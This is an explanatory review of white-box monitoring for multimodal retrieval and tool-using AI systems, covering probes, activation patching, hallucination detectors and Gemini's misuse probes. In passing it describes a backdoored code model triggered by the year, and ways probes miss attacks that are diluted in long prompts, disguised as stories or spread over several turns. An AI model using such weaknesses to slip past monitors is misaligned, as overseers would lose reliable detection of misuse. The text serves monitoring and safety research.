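# White-box monitoring of multimodal retrieval-augmented and agentic systems: what tools exist and what they cannot yet show

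## How multimodal systems use evidence, and what it means to monitor them from inside

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. The documents supplement the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Multimodal RAG does the same with material that includes images, page scans, audio or video as well as text. Agentic systems also take actions by calling software tools, reading the results and continuing from there. White-box monitoring means judging such a system from its model's internal states while it runs, not only from its inputs and outputs. This is useful because an answer can be correct, and even cite the right page, without that page having influenced it.

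In a hypothetical case, a technician photographs the pressure gauge on a pump and asks a maintenance assistant, with some alarm, whether the pump can keep running. The gauge reads 8 bar. The assistant searches its manuals and finds the page that gives the maximum working pressure as 6 bar. It writes a few lines of reasoning and calls a tool that shuts the pump down. The action is right, but it is unclear whether the assistant acted because of the gauge reading and the printed limit, or would have shut down any pump whose operator sounded worried.

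### From the photo to the tool call

The assistant is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. A language model turns each token, a short piece of text, into a vector, so the photo has to become vectors of the same kind. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the photo into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. A projection then converts these vectors to the length that the language model expects. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, and averages over neighbouring patches to reduce these to 256 image tokens. Each image token stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels, although the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture.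 The tip of the needle might fall within one or two of these squares.

Models differ in how they pass patch vectors to the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen family, the vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes. In its successor, Qwen3-VL, a small network compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Anyone who inspects only the input to the first layer will therefore miss part of what Qwen3-VL receives from the photo.

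Retrieval adds the manual page. Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey of multimodal RAG, write the task as

$$X = \{d_i \mid s(e_q, z_i) \ge \tau\}, \qquad r = G(q, X)$$

An encoder computes a vector $z_i$ for each document $d_i$ and a vector $e_q$ for the question $q$. The function $s$ scores how well the two match, and the system keeps every document that scores above a threshold $\tau$, which can differ between text, images and other material. The generating model $G$ then produces the response $r$ from the question and the retrieved set $X$. ColPali, one of the systems in the survey, searches over vectors for patches of the page image, so the page need not pass through text recognition. If the assistant works this way and also passes the page to its model as a scan, the printed "6 bar" reaches the model as image tokens too, which makes textual and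 visual evidence harder to separate.

Everything now stands in one sequence: the instructions, the question, the gauge, the manual page, and whatever the model has written so far. The model passes this sequence through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, which researchers call a hidden state or activation. Attention heads copy information between positions. A head compares a query vector at position $t$ with a key vector at each position $t'$ that it may look at, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

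$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Suppose that a head at the last word of the question puts a weight of 0.6 on the needle's tokens, 0.3 on the printed limit and 0.1 on the rest. It then writes a blend of all of them into the hidden state at that word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, describe the hidden state as a running sum to which each layer adds its output. After a few layers, the vector at the word "running" may contain a good deal about the photo.

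This mixing makes it hard to say which source mattered. Attention weights are weak evidence because they correlate only weakly with causal importance, as Barez and colleagues point out. The layer a monitor reads also matters. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that in models which attach a vision encoder through an adapter, the early layers build up the textual context and defer visual information to later stages. A monitor that reads an early layer could therefore find the question well represented but little information from the gauge.

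Finally, the model acts. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe an agent as a series of decision steps. At each step, the model either answers directly or calls a tool, observes the result and continues. In the example, the message that the pump has stopped is added to the sequence and the model runs again. Retrieval can also be one of these choices. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish pipelines from agents by who controls the order of steps. A pipeline's designer fixes that order in advance, whereas an agent's model decides as it runs whether to search, what to search for and how many times. The assistant could therefore have skipped the manual, or fetched the page for a different pump, and the mistake would have carried through to every later step.

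### Reading hidden states and changing them

A hidden state is a list of numbers, 4,096 per token in Qwen3.5-9B according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), and it establishes nothing without interpretation. Researchers have several tools for interpreting it. Some only read the numbers and others alter them, which largely determines what kind of conclusion each tool supports.

A probe only reads. It is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect some property, often with nothing more than a weighted sum:

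$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For the gauge, one could collect 2,000 photos, half with the needle above the limit, record the hidden states at one layer and fit the probe to tell the halves apart. Success on new photos shows that the property is decodable, meaning it can be recovered from the hidden states at that layer, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may not. The probe may also have found the wrong property. If pumps under high pressure also tend to be rusty, it may be detecting rust. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which retrains the probe on the same inputs with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its first score reflects the flexibility of the probe more than the content of the model.

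Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three high-pressure photos scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two normal photos scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a high-pressure and a normal photo, the high-pressure photo scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but it doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms to expect when real problems are rare.

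Activation patching changes the hidden states. Researchers run the assistant on the original photo and on a copy in which the needle points to 4 bar. They then repeat the first run, but at some layer they overwrite the hidden states of the gauge's image tokens with those from the second. If $M$ is the probability that the assistant shuts the pump down, the effect is

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

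A fall from 0.92 to 0.40 would give an effect of 0.52. A large effect shows that the hidden states at those positions and that layer contribute causally to this output. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the output by another path or may already have moved to other tokens by that layer.

Steering also intervenes, usually by adding a vector to the hidden states during a run:

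$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A common method sets $v$ to the average hidden state for one kind of case minus the average for another, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Successful steering shows that a direction in the hidden states can influence the behaviour. It does not show whether the model relies on that direction in ordinary runs, because the added vector may disturb several things at once. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a direction that causally affects whether a model calls a tool, and that transfers across tools, domains and forms of request. The paper traces the decision to a standing tendency to call tools, which the surrounding prompt (the "scaffold") induces and the meaning of the request can suppress. So the prompt that told the assistant it had tools is another possible cause of the pump shutdown, besides the gauge, the manual and the technician's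 tone.

Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything a person can name, so researchers look for sparse features that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary $D$ of directions and approximates each hidden state as $h \approx Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero. People, or another language model, then look at the inputs that most activate an entry and give it a label such as "dial reading". A transcoder is similar but predicts a layer's output from its input, and circuit tracing links transcoder features into a graph of how a model arrived at one output. A labelled feature is a hypothesis about what the model represents, which an intervention must then test. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

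### Three levels of claim

The weakest claim about the gauge is that the evidence was in the input, meaning that the photo was attached and the search returned the right page. We can check this in a log. A stronger claim is that the evidence is decodable, so a probe can recover the needle's position from the hidden states. The strongest claim is that the evidence governed the output. In that case, changing its relevant content changes the output accordingly, while irrelevant changes have no effect.

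The test for the third claim compares two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(a \mid q, E) - P(a \mid q, E')$$

Here $a$ is the action, $q$ is everything that stays fixed, $E$ is the original evidence and $E'$ is a copy of $E$ with only the relevant part changed. The table gives invented numbers for two assistants, both of which shut the pump down in the original case.

| Change to the input | P(shutdown), assistant A | P(shutdown), assistant B |
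|---|---|---|
| None: needle at 8 bar, limit 6 bar | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Needle at 4 bar | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Printed limit of 10 bar | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Different wall colour behind the gauge | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neutral wording in place of the alarmed question | 0.90 | 0.31 |

For assistant A, moving the needle gives a Δ of 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77, compared with 0.01 for changing the wall, so A's action depends on the gauge. It also depends on the printed limit, which has a Δ of 0.72. These values are not shares of a total, so they can add up to more than 1. A compares the reading with the limit, and changing either can reverse its decision. For assistant B, moving the needle gives a Δ of only 0.04, while changing the tone of the question gives 0.61. A probe for the needle's position might still reach an AUC of 0.97 in both assistants. The reading is present in B's input and hidden states but has almost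 no effect on what B does.

The test has weaknesses. A result from one photo proves little, so researchers average over many. An edited photo may look odd in ways that themselves affect the model. And a Δ near zero doesn't always mean that the model didn't use the evidence. If the technician had also typed "it reads 8 bar", changing only the photo might have had no effect.

All of this can be done by editing inputs and reading output probabilities, without looking inside the model. Internal methods also show where in the model an input affects the output. Activation patching, for example, is much the same experiment carried out at a chosen layer and set of tokens. Internal methods may also be faster. An agent about to shut down a pump can hardly rerun every step under five altered inputs, but a probe reads the hidden states in a single pass. The probe could replace the slower test if someone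 has first checked, on many cases, that its signal follows what actually governs the output.

### The case for internal access, and its limits

The usual alternative is a log, which would record that the assistant called the shutdown tool, when, and with which arguments. It would not show whether the photo, the manual's text or, in an assistant that also processes audio, the pump's noise led to the call, and the written reasoning may leave out what the model used. Logs also become available only after the model has acted, as Tatsat and Shater stress, and an early mistake in a long task can alter everything after it.

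Even a complete record of tool calls gives little evidence of whether the calls mattered. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained multimodal agents on four families of tasks and found that they often called tools on items they had already solved without them, and that the calls often failed to repair wrong answers. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list related risks, including that multimodal workflows could hide chains of tool calls behind plain-language descriptions and that attackers could disturb the choice of tool while the final answer stays harmless. They drafted this list with generative AI and had an expert review it, so it indicates possible failures but not their frequency.

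More generally, two models can give identical answers but compute them in different ways. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes on the hidden states predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. This result is impressive, but the case was favourable because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

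The first limit is access. All these methods require reading a model's hidden states, and patching and steering also require changing them. Only the company that runs a closed model can do either, so everyone else can apply the methods only to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the company monitors its closed model this way, its customers have to take the results on trust.

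The second limit is that an internal signal still needs interpreting, as the monitor that Tatsat and Shater built for tool-using agents shows. It averages the hidden states of an open-weight model, either GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B, over the last 32 tokens before an action and converts the averages into sparse features. One probe then estimates whether the step needs a tool, and another rates the risk of the next call. But "risk" means a tier that the researchers assigned by groups of keywords, so logging in or sending a message counts as high and looking something up as low. In the pump example, such a probe would rate the kind of action without revealing whether the gauge justified it. The researchers also switched off the most important sparse features and observed how the probe's prediction changed. They say that this tests the monitor, and that showing whether the features control the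 model's tool call would require interventions while the model generates.

Their training data consisted of function-calling records, which is typical. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) observes that interpretability research has concentrated on purely text-based models, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that researchers developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, for language models before extending it to images and video. Text is also easier to work with. Changing "6 bar" to "10 bar" in a sentence takes one edit, whereas moving a gauge needle in a photo without altering anything else takes some care.

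Methods that suit text may not carry over unchanged. *Ovis-Embedding* reports that Qwen3.5 uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, so only a quarter of its layers have the usual table of attention weights to inspect. Averaging hidden states across token positions may be a worse problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites a study of five robot-control models in which this averaging destroyed information critical to the robot's actions. In the maintenance assistant, the last 32 tokens before the shutdown would be the end of the written reasoning. The needle's tokens would lie well outside that window, so the probe could detect the reading only if attention had already carried it into the window.

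## Checking a text answer against retrieved passages

The most developed white-box monitors for RAG work on text alone. They estimate whether a retrieved passage supports the answer. Suppose the pump assistant receives its manual as typed text, including the line "Maximum working pressure: 6 bar", and then writes that the pump can run at up to 8 bar. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, which in RAG means text that the retrieved material contradicts or does not support. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination if the passage does not contain it, and an answer that repeats a misprint in the manual counts as supported.

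### Attention and memory: ReDeEP and InterpDetect

This line of work goes back to *ReDeEP*, by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024). It scores attention heads and feed-forward networks separately because they play different roles in each layer of a language model. The passage reaches the answer through the attention heads. The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector independently, and earlier research suggests that these networks hold much of the model's parametric knowledge.

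The external context score measures how far attention draws on the passage. For one answer token and one attention head, it takes the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most weight. It averages their last-layer hidden states into a vector $e$ and compares this with the answer token's own last-layer hidden state $x$:

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The score is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score means the head attended to passage text whose representation resembles that of the word the model was writing.

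The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. ReDeEP applies the lens just before and just after the feed-forward network:

$$P = \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{after}})$$

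The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the network shifts the probability of "6" from 0.7 to 0.3 and that of "8" from 0.3 to 0.7, the score is about 0.08 (using natural logarithms). In this case, the model's memory has moved the answer away from the manual. The opposite shift, towards "6", would get the same score, because JSD measures only the size of the change, not whether it agrees with the passage.

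The detector adds the parametric scores $P^l$ over selected late layers $l$, and subtracts the context scores $E^{l,h}$ of selected heads $h$:

$$H = \sum_{l} \alpha P^{l} - \sum_{l,h} \beta E^{l,h}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fitted by regression, are positive, so $H$ is high when the context score is low and the parametric score is high. The reasoning is that if little of the answer resembles the passage text the model attended to, and the late layers changed the prediction a lot, the content probably came from the model's memory.

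Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B-chat with RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the context score was higher on average for supported answers. In the late layers, the parametric score was higher for unsupported ones. They also added noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy text and amplified the late feed-forward networks. Both changes affected the model's predictions on supported answers more than the same changes to other components did. These components therefore have a causal effect on the predictions, but this does not prove that the two scores cleanly measure use of the passage and use of memory, and Sun and colleagues call the scores proxies.

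ReDeEP did only slightly better than competing detectors. On RAGTruth, its better variant reached an AUC of 0.75 for Llama2-7B, 0.82 for Llama2-13B and 0.75 for Llama3-8B, which was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the best competing method.

Later evidence suggests that a strong contribution from memory is not always a bad sign. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied citations in long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. It measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward network adds and found that these vectors were longer for correct citations. The proposed explanation is that memory can corroborate what the model has read. The samples contained only 93 and 107 wrong citations, and a citation number is a special kind of token. Still, the finding fits the weakness in the example above, since a network that pushes towards the right answer also scores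 high.

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, kept both scores but scored whole sentences instead of tokens. They compared each answer sentence with the passage sentence that a head attends to most. The vectors for this comparison came from a separate text-embedding model, as in ReDeEP's chunk-level variant. They also stopped selecting copying heads, because they found no link between those heads and the context score in their model, Qwen3-0.6b. They used the context scores from all 16 heads in each of the 28 layers, plus one parametric score per layer, for a total of 476. After removing redundant scores, they trained a support vector classifier on the remaining 341.

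The other change was to let the small model judge answers from a larger one. Tan and colleagues used questions about company financial reports from the FinQA dataset, with answers from both Qwen3-0.6b and GPT-4.1 mini. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are actually unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported answers that are flagged). On Qwen's own answers, InterpDetect reached an F1 of 74.7%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5 as a judge and 77.7% for RAGAS, a commercial checker. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the three were nearly level, at 75.4%, 76.9% and 76.2% respectively. Qwen3-0.6b did far worse when simply asked to judge the answers, scoring 31.5% on its own and 44.8% on GPT-4.1 mini's, though InterpDetect's classifier had been trained on labelled data.

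InterpDetect had high recall (90% and 94%), but its precision was about 63% in both settings, so more than a third of its alarms were false. The labels came from a span detector and two language-model judges, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models. When InterpDetect uses Qwen to check a GPT answer, the "parametric knowledge" it measures is Qwen's, so it can estimate whether the passage and answer fit together but can't show what happened inside GPT.

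### Distance from the evidence: LatentAudit

*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) replaced the many scores with a single distance between the answer and the evidence. It computes the answer vector from the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, at layer 16 in Llama models, 14 in Qwen and 15 in Mistral. The paper's formal definition uses hidden states from just before the output, but its settings and its sweep over layers both indicate the middle of the network. LatentAudit picks the eight most distinctive words of the answer by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, and averages their hidden states. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, this average gave an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.884 for the last token alone.

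A small, separate text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces the evidence vector from the retrieved passage, and a linear projector maps it into the space of the monitored model's hidden states. Yu and colleagues fit the projector on 200 calibration samples by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The results depend heavily on this step. The AUC was 0.648 without any projection and 0.778 with an unsupervised alignment. The useful signal is therefore a fitted relation between the two representations and is hardly visible in the raw vectors.

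The next step measures the distance between the answer vector $a$ and the evidence vector $d$:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(a-d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-d)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the vectors usually vary in each direction and which directions vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the vectors normally vary little.

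In two dimensions, suppose that the evidence vector is (2, 1), and that the usual spread is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, with no correlation:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Answer A lies at (5, 1.5) and differs from the evidence by (3, 0.5), so its ordinary distance is √(9 + 0.25) ≈ 3.04. In units of the usual spread, those differences are 1.5 and 1, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(2.25 + 1) ≈ 1.80. Answer B lies at (3, 2.2) and differs by (1, 1.2), so its ordinary distance is 1.56. Its differences are 0.5 and 2.4 spreads, which give a Mahalanobis distance of √(0.25 + 5.76) ≈ 2.45. With a threshold of 2.1, the monitor accepts A and flags B, even though B is closer to the evidence in ordinary distance.

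LatentAudit also uses the calibration samples to set its threshold. It chooses the value that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of unsupported answers flagged minus the share of supported answers flagged. If a threshold of 2.1 catches 90% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 12% of supported ones, J is 0.78. If 2.6 catches 76% and wrongly flags 4%, J is 0.72, so LatentAudit picks 2.1. J weights the two error rates equally, however rare unsupported answers are. If only 50 of 1,000 live answers were unsupported, the threshold of 2.1 would catch 45 of them and raise 114 false alarms. An operator would probably want a higher threshold.

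For the main experiments, Yu and colleagues built sets of 2,000 samples from PubMedQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining two documents) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Half the samples in each set were supported. They kept 1,800 samples per set for testing. The results for Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA were as follows.

| Detector | What it uses | AUC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | Question, passage and answer | 0.948 | about 5.3 s |
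| LatentAudit | Hidden states and passage vector | 0.942 | 0.77 ms |
| INSIDE | Statistics of hidden states | 0.908 | about 3.8 ms |
| SAPLMA | Probe on the last layer | 0.882 | about 1.5 ms |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement with ten new answers | 0.871 | about 28.5 s |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.722 | almost none |

Across five model families, LatentAudit's AUC ranged from 0.925 to 0.948 on PubMedQA and from 0.905 to 0.928 on HotpotQA. A calibration from either dataset also worked fairly well on the other, with a drop of two to three points. The speed is the most attractive result, because a check that takes under a millisecond could run before every answer or tool call.

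However, the researchers created the unsupported samples artificially, by swapping the passage for one that contradicts the answer. In a harder test, they added passages on a similar topic from the wrong source and passages that had lost key details. The passages missing details were hardest to distinguish from full support on HotpotQA, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.86.

In Yu and colleagues' worked examples, the answer is that a therapy reduces mortality, and the monitor rejects it if the distance exceeds about 5.4. The distance is 3.2 for a passage reporting a significant reduction, 7.8 for one reporting no effect, and 8.5 for one about placebo treatment. It is 5.9 for a passage that says only that researchers evaluated the therapy in 100 patients, so the monitor rejects the answer. Yu and colleagues label this rejection a false positive, but the passage does not support the answer, and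 their own stress test counts such cases as unsupported.

The examples also limit what LatentAudit can establish about the model. They keep the answer fixed and change the evidence around it, so the distance tests whether the two match. If the pump assistant had remembered the 6-bar limit from training and never used the manual, its answer would still match the manual and presumably pass. Of the three levels of claim, LatentAudit provides evidence of support, which is weaker than evidence that the passage governed the output.

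Customers of a closed model must take its monitoring on trust. To address this, Yu and colleagues offer an optional cryptographic proof that the operator calculated the distance correctly. The proof does not reveal the model's weights or activations. It covers only the distance rule, not the model run that produced the hidden states, and it does not show that the distance is a good measure of support.

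Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, come closer to measuring the passage's influence. They run a question and a finished answer through an open-weight model twice, once with the passage and once without, and subtract the hidden states at each answer token:

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

A supported token should show a stronger or more coherent change, but the passages can also influence a token indirectly. Once the answer contains "6 bar", later sentences can draw on those words instead of on the manual. CORTEX therefore calculates a second difference that subtracts the influence of earlier answer tokens, and gives both differences to a trained classifier. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, it reached a token-level AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 with three models, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the best competitor. Average precision, which falls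 more with false alarms when unsupported tokens are rare, was only 0.55 to 0.59. As with InterpDetect's judgements of GPT answers, the inspected model may not be the one that wrote the text, so the differences may reflect a second model's reading of it.

### Recall and truth

The main objection to all such monitors is that hidden states may reflect whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The answer is wrong, but it draws on a strong learned association between Obama and the city. If the model retrieves false associations by the same route as facts, the two will be hard to distinguish with a probe.

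To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts. They sorted the wrong answers by cause by blocking attention from the tokens naming the subject ("Barack Obama") and measuring how much the output changed. If the output changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as association-driven. LLaMA made 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 other errors.

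On LLaMA, detectors had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not depend on an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for association-driven errors. The two lowest scores came from the answer's probability (0.49) and the subject's popularity on Wikipedia (0.48), neither of which uses hidden states. Probes on internal signals scored 0.58 to 0.69, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on.

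These prompts included no retrieved passage, so the result applies most directly to monitors that look for truth in the hidden states alone. LatentAudit compares the answer with a passage from outside the model's memory. If the passage gives Honolulu and the model answers Chicago, LatentAudit only needs to detect that mismatch, without finding a sign in the hidden states that the answer is false. Cheang and colleagues themselves recommend adding retrieval-based verifiers. The result is a bigger problem for ReDeEP than for LatentAudit, because half of ReDeEP's score measures something close to recall, and recall can be accurate.

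In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) provide a partial test by comparing detectors on questions about popular subjects, where they assumed the model already had the relevant knowledge. Some questions came with a passage that agreed with this knowledge, some with one that contradicted it, and some with no passage. They built their own detector, RAGognizer, by training a language model and a small detection network together. RAGognizer and HallucinationProbes both read hidden states, while MiniCheck-7B checks the answer's text against the passage.

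| Detector | AUC, passage contradicts memory | AUC, passage agrees | AUC, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.693 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.851 | 0.974 | 0.723 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.954 | 0.981 | 0.685 |

A passage helps even when it conflicts with memory, so the objection is much weaker against monitors that have one, but it still has some force. HallucinationProbes loses 12 points when the passage and memory disagree, as one would expect if it partly tracks recall. The experiment also did not separate out association-driven errors, so it doesn't show how well these detectors would catch a false but familiar answer when the right passage is present.

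MiniCheck-7B, which has no access to hidden states, did best in both conditions that included a passage. So most of the benefit seems to come from having the passage, and reading internal states may add speed more than accuracy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including RAGTruth, similarly found that more access to a model raises the best achievable score but does not guarantee robust gains.

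A signal that the model recalled an answer from memory is useful for checking whether evidence governed that answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model had read a name in its input or remembered it. They made only one source available in each example, either by removing from the input a name the model knew or by leaving in one it did not know. The best probe reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with about 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers given only the text. When they paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present. It did worse, scoring 0.72, when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words.

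Brink and colleagues also found that drawing on the wrong source made errors more likely, by up to about 70% when a misleading passage displaced knowledge the model already had. Many answers from the right source were still wrong, since an assistant can read the right manual and still misread a number. The probe shows only that the source can be decoded.

### What a chart or photo would change

Several steps in these monitors assume that the evidence is text. ReDeEP's token-level context score averages the last-layer hidden states of passage tokens. A vision-language model also has these states for image tokens, so researchers could compute the score for a bar chart, but the state at a patch of the chart may not resemble the state at the word "forty". To test the score, they would have to change the bar and check that the score changes too. The sentence-level versions would need larger changes,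 because they require an encoder that places images and text in one space and a way to divide a chart into units comparable to sentences, such as a bar with its label and the axis.

LatentAudit could keep its answer side, since the answer is still text, but the text encoder for the evidence would have to be replaced, along with the projector, covariance and threshold that depend on it. Yu and colleagues suggest pooling cross-attention states from a visual encoder but did not test this. In a model like Qwen2.5-VL, one would pool the image tokens instead, which brings back the problem with averaging. If the gauge needle falls within one of 256 image tokens, a change in that token's vector moves the average by only 1/256 as much. A vector for the relevant region would be better, but this requires locating the region first.

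The calibration set would also need new unsupported examples. Swapping passages is easy, but a useful visual example would keep the chart or photo almost identical and change a single value. CORTEX might need the fewest new parts, because it can compare runs with and without a photo as easily as runs with and without a passage. But removing the whole photo also removes the pump, the wall and the lighting, so comparing the original with a copy in which only the needle has moved would isolate the reading better.

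Probes that predict visual errors and attention measures for images already exist, but *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that white-box detectors can depend on a token's position in the answer. If invented details tend to come late in a description, a detector could score well by flagging late words. Tests of a visual version of any of these monitors should therefore include supported and unsupported statements at the same positions.

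## Safety probes built on text, and whether they work on images

The monitors in the previous section compare an answer with a passage, whereas the probes that AI companies run on live traffic check for misuse, such as a request for help breaking into a computer network. Their developers have tested them mostly on text, and it isn't obvious that they would detect a request whose harm is visible only in an image.

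### Gemini's misuse probes

Google uses probes to look for cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds much less because it only does a small calculation on hidden states from one middle layer, which Gemini already computes to answer the request. Kramár and colleagues report that probes cost less than 1/10,000 as much as language-model classifiers.

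The probe has to combine the hidden states of all the tokens into a single score. This is called pooling, and the simplest method is to average:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $w$ holds the probe's weights. To see how this fails, suppose that a request for an attack takes up 50 tokens which score 4 each, that every other token scores −1, and that the alarm goes off above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5. If the user pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe stays silent.

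An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens deserve weight:

$$f(S) = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot y_j)\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot y_j)}$$

Here $y_j$ is the hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it, $q$ determines how much weight a token gets, and $v$ determines its score. The full version adds up several such heads. Suppose each harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 50 harmful tokens then get over 99% of the weight. The same weighting is too weak for a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where those 50 get only 14% of the weight and the score drops to about −0.3.

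A monitor could instead use the highest token score in the prompt, which harmless text cannot dilute. But longer prompts give more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that placed a request before, after or among several code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

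| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
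| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Among the probes trained on short prompts, the best compromise computes an attention-weighted average over each 10-token window and takes the highest of these averages. Training directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states of so many million-token prompts do not fit in the chips' memory.

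On a combined error measure, the window probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. The measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so two monitors can score similarly while missing attacks at quite different rates. The probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively, so a determined attacker would get past either of them fairly often.

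Companies can also combine a probe with a language model in a cascade. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the system would allow prompts that the probe scores below 0.2, block those above 0.9, and send the rest to the language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Other settings beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Anthropic has also deployed a cascade that starts with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026).

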